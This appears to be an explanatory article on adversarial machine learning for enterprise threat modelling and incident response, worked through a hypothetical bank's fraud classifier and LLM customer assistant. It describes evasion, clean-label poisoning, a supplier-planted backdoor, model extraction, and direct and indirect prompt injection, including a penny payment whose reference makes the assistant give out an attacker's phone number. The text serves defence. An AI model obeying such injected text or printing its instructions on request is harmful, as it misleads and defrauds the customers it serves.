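# Adversarial machine learning in enterprise threat modelling and incident response

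## Threat modelling, incident response and attacks on machine learning

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks that exploit how a machine-learning model learns or responds, and of the defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the model's outputs fit a set of training examples. The finished model then applies those numbers to new inputs. An attacker can corrupt the training examples so that the model misbehaves, or design an input that causes even a well-trained model to give the wrong answer.

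Security teams have two established practices for dealing with attackers. They start with threat modelling, in which they set out what a system contains, who might attack it and how, and what they will do about it. Incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from a security incident. Both practices were developed for ordinary software and need some changes to fit machine learning systems.

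### A bank with two models

A hypothetical retail bank uses a classifier to score card payments for fraud. The classifier receives about fifty figures for each payment, such as the amount, the hour and the merchant's record of disputes, and returns a score that is normally between 0 and 1. The bank blocks any payment that scores 0.6 or more. Every week it retrains the classifier on recent transactions, which staff have marked as honest or fraudulent, and on a feed of merchant data that it buys from an outside supplier.

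The bank also runs a customer assistant in its app. The assistant uses a large language model, which produces text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. An outside company hosts the model. When a customer asks a question, the bank's software searches a retrieval store (here a collection of fee tables, policies and help pages) and sends the most relevant passages to the model with the question. The assistant can read the customer's balance and transactions but cannot move money. The hosting company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, so the bank is responsible to its customers for a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

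In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) divide the field into predictive AI, such as the fraud classifier, and generative AI, such as the assistant. In March 2025 they judged that predictive systems still made up most industrial applications.

### The four questions of threat modelling

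Threat modellers usually work through four questions. What are we building? What can go wrong? What will we do about it? Did we do it well?

The answer to "What are we building?" is an inventory and a diagram. A conventional diagram might show the fraud classifier as one box, with payments going in and scores coming out. That leaves out the weekly retraining, the merchant feed and the staff who mark transactions. It also does not show that anyone who buys something with one of the bank's cards adds a line to next week's training data.

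The answer to "What can go wrong?" is a list of threats, usually compiled with the help of published catalogues of attacker techniques. The next question, "What will we do about it?", is answered by choosing a response to each threat. The bank might check the merchant feed before each retraining, stop the assistant from displaying web links, add a duty to warn to the provider's contract, or accept a risk it considers small enough.

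The question "Did we do it well?" is harder to answer for a model than for most software. Modern cryptography often uses algorithms with formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Researchers have also begun to prove limits on how well common defences can work. People therefore adopt most defences because they seem to work, and rely on them until someone finds a way to bypass them. In June NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. For the bank, this is a reason to review its threat model on a schedule, such as at each weekly retraining.

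### The incident response cycle

The standard American guide to incident response is NIST's Special Publication 800-61. Its line goes back to a 1991 document, as Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, recounts. The 2012 revision drew the work as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That picture suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually finish in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which is the guide's third revision. They replaced the circle with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework:

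- Govern: set the organisation's strategy, expectations and policy for managing cybersecurity risk. At the bank, somebody must have the authority to switch off the assistant on a Sunday night.
- Identify: understand the current risks. The threat model belongs here.
- Protect: put safeguards in place, such as checks on the merchant feed.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on an incident once the team has detected it.
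- Recover: restore what the incident affected, which for the bank may mean an earlier version of the classifier.

Only detecting, responding and recovering are incident response proper. The other three functions are broader risk management that makes the response possible. Improvement is technically a category within Identify, but it applies throughout the cycle. Staff feed in lessons from any function as soon as they learn them, whereas in the old circular model they held most lessons for a review at the end.

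The guide also distinguishes an event, which is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt, from an incident. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system, or one that breaks or threatens to break law or security policy. The distinction is harder to apply to a model than to a stolen password, because a fraud classifier produces wrong scores every day with no attacker involved.

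Nelson and colleagues expect many people besides the incident handlers to take part in incident response. Leaders may have to approve shutting down a critical service. Lawyers review plans and contracts, and system owners advise on what to restore first. The examples have no separate entry for the people who train models, and the bank would need to add one, because only they can explain why this week's classifier differs from last week's. An outside service provider may notice an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them, but the contract must specify beforehand what the provider may do and whom it must tell. Many organisations write up their procedures as playbooks, which list the steps people should take in a given kind of situation.

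How far the guide covers AI is still under discussion. Nelson separates incidents by the role AI plays in them. AI can be the victim or target, a deceiver (as in a more convincing phishing message), or a force-multiplier that runs an attack or helps a defender. AML concerns AI as the target. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists an update of SP 800-61, last revised in 2025, among the key areas for future work.

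### The taxonomy, and why it now reads "SI"

The current reference for the names of attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft that NIST released on 9 November 2026 as SP 2400-102. It keeps the title of the 2025 edition and still classifies attacks by type of learning method, stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The new material covers agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions with little supervision. In its announcement, NIST (2026) described attacks on agents as the draft's focus and pointed to a new index of them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so details may change.

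The draft follows several earlier documents. The first version, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), never got past the draft stage. NIST replaced it in 2023 with a new draft numbered AI 100-2. NIST published guidelines under that number in January 2024 and a revised edition in 2025, which remains the latest final text.

The abstract of the 2025 edition refers to "AI systems", while the 2026 abstract refers to "SI systems", short for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order binds executive departments and agencies. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security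 Agency, also uses SI throughout. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that not every agency has adopted the new term.

In these NIST documents, SI means what AI meant before, so it covers systems such as fraud classifiers. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. A compliance team searching federal guidance should try both terms.

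### The main attacks

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Write x for the original input, f for the model and d for the change. The attacker looks for a d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is the budget, the largest change the attacker can afford or hide. Arithmetic shows why a small budget can be enough. Suppose the bank's fraud score is a weighted sum of fifty figures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. A thief who could move each figure by 0.05 in the helpful direction would lower the score by 0.005 fifty times over, or 0.25 in all. A payment that scored 0.80 would now score 0.55 and go through.

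Real thieves can change fewer figures, because they choose the amount, the hour and the shop but cannot rewrite the cardholder's past spending. When only ten figures can be changed, the same method lowers the score to 0.75, and the bank still blocks the payment. Researchers working on images have mostly asked whether a person would notice the change; Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that a vision system took for speed-limit signs. For the bank, the limit on an attacker's changes depends far more on which figures an outsider controls.

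Poisoning corrupts the training data, the model's weights or a document store, so that the system misbehaves later. The first such attacks, in 2006 and 2008, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms and software that filtered spam. At the bank, a fraudster could open an online shop and run small, legitimate purchases through it for months. Each weekly retraining would strengthen the model's association between the shop and legitimate purchases, and the fraudster would then use the shop to charge stolen cards. The taxonomy calls this clean-label poisoning. A check for mislabelled transactions would not catch it, because the early purchases were legitimate and correctly labelled.

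A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger. Suppose a corrupt employee at the merchant-data supplier assigns a rare category code to several hundred shops with no history of fraud. The classifier learns to treat the code as a sign that a payment is safe. Months later, the employee assigns the same code to a shop that takes stolen cards, and the classifier approves its payments. Its performance on all other payments is unchanged, so a routine accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. The attacker has to place the trigger in both the training data and the live input, and Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both.

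Privacy attacks extract information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Models often assign higher confidence to training examples than to similar new ones, so an attacker who could see the classifier's exact scores might work out that a certain customer's payment was among the bank's past cases. Other privacy attacks reconstruct records or infer a sensitive attribute of a person in them.

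In model extraction, the attacker copies the model. A gang that tries thousands of payments and records which ones the bank declines can use the results to train an imitation of the bank's classifier. The gang can then practise evading the classifier on the copy without alerting the bank. NIST's taxonomy also classes extraction as a privacy attack, because the field uses "privacy" to cover the secrecy of both the model and the data.

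Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text, for example by telling a bank's assistant to ignore its rules and print its confidential setup instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf. An attacker could send a customer one penny, with a payment reference instructing the assistant to give out the attacker's phone number for security checks. When the customer next asks about recent payments, the software passes that reference to the model with the rest of the statement, and the customer may end up calling the attacker. This can happen even if the assistant has read-only access to accounts.

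### What the attacker knows and controls

These attacks require different capabilities, and the differences largely determine which attacks the bank should worry about. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models, though one of them, the label limit, is a restriction.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or alter some training examples | Make purchases that enter the weekly retraining, or tamper with the merchant feed |
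| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Break into the storage that holds the classifier |
| Testing data control | Alter inputs to the finished model | Choose the amount, hour and shop for a payment |
| Source code control | Change the training code or its libraries | Slip a malicious change into an open-source library |
| Query access | Submit inputs and observe outputs | Try stolen cards |
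| Label limit | Supply examples without choosing their labels | Make purchases that the bank's own staff will mark |

The threat model needs another entry for the assistant, covering the ability to put text where the assistant will read it. At the bank, anyone who can send a customer a payment has that ability.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume it to find out how a defence holds up in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows next to nothing and works through the ordinary interface, seeing only the system's responses. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They may know the model's architecture without its parameters, or know which figures go into it,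 and the taxonomy describes the second assumption as important in finance. The assistant is easy to study in this way if the provider sells the same language model to the public, because an attacker can buy access and practise in private.

### Three differences from ordinary software

Many attacks on AI systems are ordinary break-ins, and ordinary methods deal with them. Threat modelling and incident response need to change for adversarial machine learning because the bank's models differ from its other software in three ways.

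The flaw may lie in a model's learned behaviour rather than in code. When an attacker exploits a bug, engineers can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and show that the old attack fails. In the case of the fraudster's well-behaved shop, the code works as intended. The fault lies in numbers throughout the model that were set during training on thousands of transactions. To remove it, the bank has to find the bad data and retrain the model, and it may never learn where in the model the fault was.

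A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same input may give different outputs, and an injected instruction may work on one occasion and fail on the next. NIST, NSA and CISA list the "nondeterministic nature" of agents among the reasons incidents go beyond established practice. An investigator can conclude very little from a few clean replays. If an injection works one time in twenty, twenty replays have only a 64% chance of reproducing it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the bank would need 59 replays to reach 95%. The classifier gives the same payment the same score all week, but it too may give a different one after the next retraining.

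Attackers can put instructions in data, as they do in SQL injection, where they type database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable defence, because the bank's rules, the customer's question and the attacker's payment reference all reach the model as one run of text. Accordingly, when an agent acts on an injected prompt or a planted backdoor, NIST, NSA and CISA class the action as "instructed" by the attacker. Anyone modelling threats to the assistant therefore has to treat every document, web page and payment reference that reaches the model as a possible source of commands.

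## Mapping an AI system and listing the threats to it

Analysts usually start a threat model with a data-flow diagram. It shows the people and outside companies involved, the organisation's programs and data stores, and arrows for the data that moves between them. The analyst draws a dotted line, called a trust boundary, across any arrow where data passes from a party the organisation trusts less into a part of the system it trusts more. Analysts look for threats mostly at these boundaries, so they often miss a threat if they leave a boundary off the diagram.

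For the bank's assistant, one question from a customer sets off this sequence:

1. The customer types a question into the app.
2. The bank's software searches the retrieval store and picks the closest passages.
3. The software joins the passages and the question to the system prompt, which holds the bank's standing instructions, and sends the whole text (the prompt) to the provider.
4. If the answer depends on the customer's account, the model returns a request to use a tool. The tool is a small program at the bank that fetches recent transactions. The software adds these to the prompt and sends it again.
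5. The provider's model returns an answer.
6. The app displays the answer, and the software writes the exchange to a log.

An ordinary diagram would show the boundaries between the customer's phone and the bank and between the bank and the provider, but it would probably leave out three others.

The transaction database needs a boundary between its trusted and untrusted columns. The payment reference belongs on the untrusted side, although an analyst would normally trust the whole database because only the bank's own programs can write to it. A stranger who sends a customer one penny chooses the words of the reference. The amounts and dates can stay on the trusted side.

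The prompt also contains a boundary between the retrieved text and the bank's instructions. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, guidance for generative and agentic systems, treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right because assumptions about trust "quietly accumulate" there. The analyst can draw this boundary, but the bank cannot fully enforce it, because the only safeguard is the model that the attacker is trying to fool.

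The last omission is the path from the model back to the app. Developers tend to treat their assistant's answers as their own content. After a successful injection, an answer contains whatever the attacker wanted, so the app should treat answers as untrusted input.

The diagram of the fraud classifier needs a trust boundary on each arrow into the training set: the week's payments, the merchant feed and the labels that staff add.

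### Listing the assets

After drawing the diagram, the analyst lists what an attacker might want to change, steal or destroy. It helps to note who can alter each item, since this is often more people than expected.

- Training data: cardholders and shops add to it with every purchase, and the supplier's staff add to it through the merchant feed. Poisoning and backdoors enter here, and membership inference is an attempt to get information out.
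- Labels: the bank's staff write them, often on the word of a customer who disputes a payment. Someone who falsely disputes payments to an honest shop can get them marked as fraud.
- Weights: the classifier's weights sit in the bank's storage, where an intruder could copy or replace them. The assistant's weights sit with the provider, out of the bank's sight.
- System prompt: the bank's engineers write it, and any customer can try to make the assistant reveal or disregard it.
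- Retrieval store: whoever edits the help pages can change what the assistant tells every customer.
- Tools: the account tool can read balances, so an attacker who steers the model may be able to steer the tool.
- Logs: they contain customers' questions and balances, which makes them worth stealing. They are also evidence, which makes them worth erasing.

Microsoft's guidance also includes assets that appear on no diagram, such as users' safety and their trust in the answers. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect these assets, and advises writing down early what the system must never do. The bank's list might start with "never give a customer a phone number that is not ours".

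### STRIDE's six categories

The analyst then checks the diagram and the assets against STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft. Each of its six letters stands for a kind of threat that breaks one security property.

| Category | Property it breaks | Ordinary example | Attacks on the bank's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A thief logs in as a customer | An impostor server answers in place of the provider's model |
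| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder alters a stored balance | Poisoning; backdoors |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee deletes the record of a login | Someone erases the prompt behind a harmful answer |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An intruder copies the customer database | Membership inference; model extraction; leaks of the system prompt |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of traffic takes the app offline | Poisoning that makes scores useless; floods of costly questions |
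| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A clerk gains an administrator's rights | Prompt injection; evasion (disputed) |

Prompt injection fits the last row well, because a stranger's text gains the force of the bank's own instructions. Evasion is harder to classify. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019), compare targeted evasion to remote elevation of privilege, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model. Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* (2021), which adapts STRIDE to machine learning, lists stealthy changes to raw data under four categories, but not under tampering. Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, calls much the same attack tampering in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The classification of model extraction is also unsettled, and Marshall and colleagues put a question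 mark after the comparison they offer for it.

The category matters because it affects where analysts look. A thief who uses a stolen card causes a payment message to be sent, and can choose an amount and an hour that the classifier scores low without tampering with the message itself. An analyst who asks whether an outsider could tamper with the message will check that the network encrypts and authenticates it, cross tampering off, and miss this attack.

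### STRIDE-AI

Before applying STRIDE, Mauri and Damiani follow a model from its requirements through data collection, training, tuning and deployment to maintenance, and list the assets that each stage produces or uses. They then ask how each asset could fail to perform its function. Each failure breaks one or more of the six properties, and each broken property corresponds to a STRIDE threat.

Mapping an AI system turns up assets that a security team might overlook. One is validation data, the examples engineers use to check a model during training. Engineers often stop training when errors on this data begin to rise, so an attacker who alters a small part of it can cut training short. Another is the set of held-out test cases, which are special inputs for checking a model already in service. An attacker who doctors them could make a damaged classifier look healthy.

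Mauri and Damiani also redefine the security properties for machine learning. Under their definition, availability requires outputs that are useful and "clearly distinguishable from random noise". A fraud classifier that returns random scores within ten milliseconds is therefore unavailable, although an ordinary uptime monitor would report no fault.

Their definition of confidentiality compares two models. Let f be the labelled training set and F the model that engineers train on it. Take out one entry e, put a random entry r in its place, and train again:

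f′ = f − {e} + {r}, which gives a new model F′

The training set is confidential if someone who observes F, trained with example e, can infer no more about e than someone who observes F′, trained without it. At the bank, e might be one customer's disputed payment. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour models, fail this test outright. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new item by copying the label of the most similar stored example, so every installed copy of the model contains the whole training set.

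The method's case study concerns Light-source, a European renewable-energy company that used machine learning to predict equipment failures. Sensors at power stations sent readings to a data-logger card, which signed them cryptographically. The company's systems removed identifying details and passed the readings to an outside analytics platform, which ran the model. Mauri and Damiani identified nine assets and analysed one of them, the stream of training data, in detail. The stream needed authenticity and integrity, so the threats to it were spoofing and tampering.

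They then drew a threat tree, a diagram that splits a threat into the conditions an attacker has to meet. For tampering, one branch was injecting false readings and another was flipping the labels on real ones. The loggers' signatures let them delete the first branch, but they kept the second because the company attached the labels after the loggers had signed. Tampering averaged 4.4 out of 10 and spoofing 4.0, both "medium", on a quick scoring scale whose reliability is doubtful.

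The signature result also applies to the bank. If the merchant-data supplier signs its feed, the signature proves where the feed came from, but not that the data is true. A corrupt employee's false category codes would arrive with a valid signature.

The case study is weaker evidence for the method, because Mauri and Damiani applied it to only one system themselves and did not compare their list with what analysts using plain STRIDE would have found. The tables also need careful reading, because a threat listed under one asset can damage another. For example, the row for labelled data includes an attack that adds random samples until training cannot produce a useful model. The model loses availability, but the row assigns only authenticity and integrity to labelled data, so an analyst has to trace each threat to the assets downstream.

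The definition of integrity has a larger gap for the bank. It covers only changes and additions by "unauthorized third parties", but the fraudster with the well-behaved shop is an authorised cardholder using the system as the bank intended. Read literally, the definition does not cover the fraudster's actions.

### Assuming the training data is already compromised

The guidance from Marshall and colleagues deals with that case better. It tells reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and the company that supplies it. In 2019 they considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because standard ways to detect it were lacking and so many models learned from public data that nobody had checked. They supply long lists of review questions, and several of them are uncomfortable for the bank:

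- Do you train on input from users? The bank does, every week.
- If someone poisoned the data, how would you know? A jump in one merchant category might show it, provided somebody measures the mix of the data each day.
- Can your data suppliers report a compromise to their customers? Marshall and colleagues add, "Are they even capable of that?" The bank has never asked.
- Does the model return raw confidence scores? Shoppers see only an approval or a refusal, so each attempt teaches an attacker little.
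- What would it take to make the model turn away legitimate users? A few dozen false disputes against one shop might be enough.
- Could you trace bad data to the day it entered, and go back to an earlier model? The bank would need records of where its data came from, along with the old models.

The document also lists eleven threats, each with mitigations and an estimate of severity. One of them is an ordinary attack on the software around the model. Marshall and colleagues thought this was still easier than attacking the learning, so the team should not neglect the old threats when considering the new ones.

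Shostack welcomed the guidance but thought that many of its questions amounted to "did you diagram?". A team that diagrams its training data and where that data comes from already knows whether it trains on users' input. Shostack was also puzzled by the advice to change how one views trust boundaries, since threat modelling had always meant tracking all of them. That objection is fair for training data, but the boundary inside the prompt is harder to fit into the old practice because no program can reliably enforce it.

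Shostack also complained that review questions suggest a security adviser who arrives just before launch. Asking the same questions in the future tense ("how will you know?") helps people who are still designing the system, when it is easy to change.

### Would an analyst find evasion?

A companion to Microsoft's guidance described an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reads a healthy scan as abnormal, and claimed that the attack needed no special privileges. Shostack sketched the likely system and disagreed, because replacing an image already in the hospital's store with an altered copy requires permission to write there. The diagram showed that part of the new attack relied on a familiar one, unauthorised changes to stored files.

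Shostack then conceded, more seriously, that an analysis centred on STRIDE would not normally discover such perturbation attacks, which are a form of evasion, unless the analysts had special training. STRIDE prompts people to ask who can alter data, but gives them no reason to suspect that a small, permitted change might flip a model's answer. The objection is stronger for the bank than for the hospital, because a card thief can submit payments without access to any data store.

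Catalogues of known techniques are the obvious remedy. The main one is ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE. It copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Each column is a tactic, meaning an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and lists techniques for achieving it. The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen, such as Reconnaissance and Exfiltration, have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which ranges from using a product to knowing a model's internals, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

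ATLAS also contains mitigations and case studies. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's testers attacked an internal model that decided requests for cloud resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled badly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. A gang with stolen cards could follow the same steps to attack the bank's classifier.

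An analyst uses the catalogue after drawing the diagram. ATLAS tags each technique with the kinds of system it affects (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or the enterprise around them), so the bank can check the classifier and the assistant separately. For each technique, the analyst checks whether any arrow on the diagram gives an outsider the access that the technique requires. If so, the analyst adds the technique to the list and notes the arrow beside it.

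MITRE's maturity ratings can help decide which techniques to read about first. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, while "Demonstrated" and "Realized" require stronger evidence. MITRE currently rates training-data poisoning and model extraction as Realized, and membership inference as Feasible. These ratings describe evidence worldwide, not the bank's own exposure.

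An analyst with ATLAS open and no special training would probably find evasion. The entry "Craft Adversarial Data" describes inputs modified to make a model err, and adds that the change need not always be invisible to people. That is enough for the analyst to put "payments shaped to score low" on the bank's list. How bad the threat is depends on whether a thief controls ten of the classifier's figures or all fifty, and to find that out the analyst needs the diagram and a conversation with the people who built the model. The catalogue makes up for an analyst's unfamiliarity with these threats, which was the core of Shostack's objection, but somebody still has to understand the model.

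ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to about 101 by May 2026, so a threat model based on the September release was well out of date by May. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates monthly. Several banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds, contributed to the latest round of work.

Entries also overlap. The penny payment with a hostile reference matches at least three of them. It is indirect prompt injection, and it also fits two MITRE entries. *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* covers any public application that accepts text, and MITRE warns that prompts planted this way may persist and affect many users. In *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, the attacker leaves content for an agent's tools to fetch. The bank should list the payment as one threat with three references,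 because separate entries would lengthen the list without covering anything more.

### The OWASP lists and the crosswalk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes shorter lists ranked by importance. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models, and a separate list covers agents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the August 2026 edition of the LLM list puts prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than it can safely use). Next come supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical indexes behind many retrieval stores), and improper output handling.

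None of the ten categories is evasion of a classifier. The list suits the bank's assistant, but a team that used only this list would have little guidance on threats to the fraud model.

For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection kept first place, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involved it. Attackers may seldom use it, but victims may also seldom notice it, so the low count is weak reassurance. If the bank did not store its prompts, for example, the only trace of a successful attack might be a customer complaining about a strange phone call. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, thought the experts' opinions and the incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency,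 which rose from sixth place to third.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, added in September, is for people who must follow several frameworks at once. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU's AI Act, and documents from NIST and the standards body ISO. A compliance officer at the bank can start from a threat in the table below, find the matching vulnerability, and see which controls in each framework address it. The officer can also look for listed threats for which the bank has adopted none of the matching controls. The mapping does not establish that the bank has the vulnerability or that a control works.

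Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends ATLAS because teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook risks or turn security into a box-ticking exercise. But a team can also treat the ATLAS catalogue as a checklist. Starting from the diagram helps prevent this, because the team then has to identify a real place where an attacker could get in for each threat it lists.

### The threat table for the bank's assistant

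The bank's analyst follows a customer's question through its six steps and writes down what could cross each boundary. The first version of the table has eight rows.

| Threat | Entry point | Asset | Effect | Control | Log source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile payment reference | A stranger's payment to the customer | Customer's trust in the answer | Assistant gives out the attacker's phone number | App removes phone numbers that are not on the bank's list | Full prompts; removed numbers |
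| Hostile chat message | Chat box | System prompt | Assistant prints its instructions | Engineers keep secrets out of the system prompt | Chat messages and answers |
| Planted document | Editing system for help pages | Retrieval store | Every customer who asks about a fee gets a false answer | A second employee approves each edit | Edit history; passages used in each answer |
| Request for someone else's account | Chat box or injected text | Account tool | Assistant shows another customer's balance | Tool takes the account number from the login | Tool calls, with login and account |
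| Leak through a web link | Injected text | Customer data | A link carries the balance to the attacker's site | App displays no outside links or images | Blocked links |
| Costly questions | Automated chat sessions | Budget and service | High bills and slow answers | Limits on the number and length of questions | Provider's usage records |
| Changed model | Provider's update process | Language model | Assistant obeys injections it used to ignore | Contract fixes the version; bank retests before a change | Model version in each reply |
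| Erased evidence | Administrator's account | Logs | Bank cannot show what the assistant told a customer | Separate store that accepts new entries but no edits | Access records of that store |

The threat in the row on other people's accounts depends on where the software gets the account number when the model requests transactions. If the software accepts a number from the model, an attacker who controls the model's output can name any account. The model can get only the customer's own data, whatever it requests, if the software takes the number from the customer's login instead.

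The controls differ in strength for the same reason. Microsoft recommends clearly marking untrusted text inside the prompt, and the bank should do so, but this helps only when the model treats the marked text as untrusted. The login check, the link filter and the spending limits work even after an injection has succeeded. Microsoft assumes that some failures will happen and describes the aim as limiting their "blast radius". Wherever possible, each row should have at least one control that still works after such a failure.

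Some controls also cover more than one row. MITRE (2026) mapped the weaknesses of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, onto ATLAS and traced the flow of an attack to look for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers have to rely on. At the bank, a false phone number and a link that leaks data both have to pass through the program that prepares answers for display. A filter there stops them whether the hostile text came from a payment reference, a help page or a source nobody has identified yet.

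The team can then test the threats in each row. MITRE's project has produced scripts that imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester choose the model. Cunningham and Dotter describe plans to release the code. The bank needs only two test accounts and a penny to test the first row. A tester sends the payment, asks the assistant about recent transactions several dozen times, and checks both what the app displays and whether the full prompt reached the log.

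## Ranking the threats by likelihood and harm

The bank's team has a table of threats to the assistant and a similar list for the fraud classifier. It cannot build every control at once, so it has to decide which threats to deal with first. Security teams usually rank threats by risk, which combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. For attacks on models, the harm is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood, because nobody knows how often these attacks happen.

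For each threat, the analyst considers:

- Access: anyone can send a customer a penny, but planting false category codes in the merchant feed takes a job at the supplier.
- Cost: the fraudster with the well-behaved shop has to run it for months before earning anything.
- Attempts: a card thief gets a few tries before the bank blocks the card. Nothing limits how many pennies a stranger can send.
- Damage: how much money or data people lose, and how many of them lose it.
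- Reversibility: the bank can refund a card payment, but it cannot take back a leaked balance.
- Detection: the chance that somebody notices a failed attempt in time to stop the next one.

An attacker is much more likely to succeed against a language model with repeated attempts. If a hostile payment reference works one time in twenty, an attacker who gets three tries has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95³). With a hundred tries, the chance is over 99%.

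Detection works against this. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds, and d the chance that the bank notices a failed try and shuts the attacker out. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

P = p / (p + d − pd)

If p and d are both 0.05, the attacker wins 51% of the time. Doubling d or halving p lowers that to 34%. The bank can therefore gain as much from better monitoring as from a more resistant model, at least against an attacker who cannot come back under another name.

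### Four of the bank's threats

The analyst first ranks the threats as if the bank had no controls against them, since the ranking decides which controls to build first.

| Threat | Access and cost | Attempts | Damage | Reversible? | Chance of detection | Rank now | Rank if the assistant can move money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments shaped to score low | Stolen cards | A few per card | The amount of each payment | Yes, at the bank's expense | High, once cardholders complain | 1 | 2 |
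| Poisoning through a well-behaved shop | A shop and months of purchases | One slow attempt per shop | Many stolen cards charged at one shop | Partly; the bank must also retrain | Low until complaints arrive | 2 | 3 |
| Hostile payment reference | A penny | No limit | Savings of customers who call the false number | Seldom | Low | 3 | 1 |
| Membership inference | Exact scores, which shoppers never see | Very few | A fact about one customer's payments | No | Low | 4 | 4 |

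Shaped payments rank first because card thieves are numerous and already have what they need. The hostile reference needs the fewest resources of any attack in the table, but for now it works only if a customer calls a number and believes whoever answers. Another analyst might reasonably rank it second.

Now suppose the bank lets the assistant make transfers, and an attacker sends 10,000 customers a penny each. If one in ten asks the assistant about recent payments while the reference is still on the statement, and the injection works one time in twenty, there are 50 successful injections. With the read-only assistant, there would be five victims if one in ten of those customers called the false number. There could be 50 if the assistant had a transfer tool, because the attacker would no longer have to persuade anyone. The fraud classifier would not help, as it scores only card payments.

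These figures are invented. The tenfold jump comes entirely from removing the phone call, since the model and the injected text are the same in both cases. If the app made the customer confirm every new payee on a separate screen, outside the model's control, the threat would drop down the list again. The team should therefore redo the ranking whenever somebody proposes a new tool, before engineers connect it.

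### Severity schemes

Most of the industry rates ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst records details such as whether the attack works over a network, whether the victim has to do anything, and how badly it harms confidentiality, and a formula turns the entries into a score from 0 to 10.

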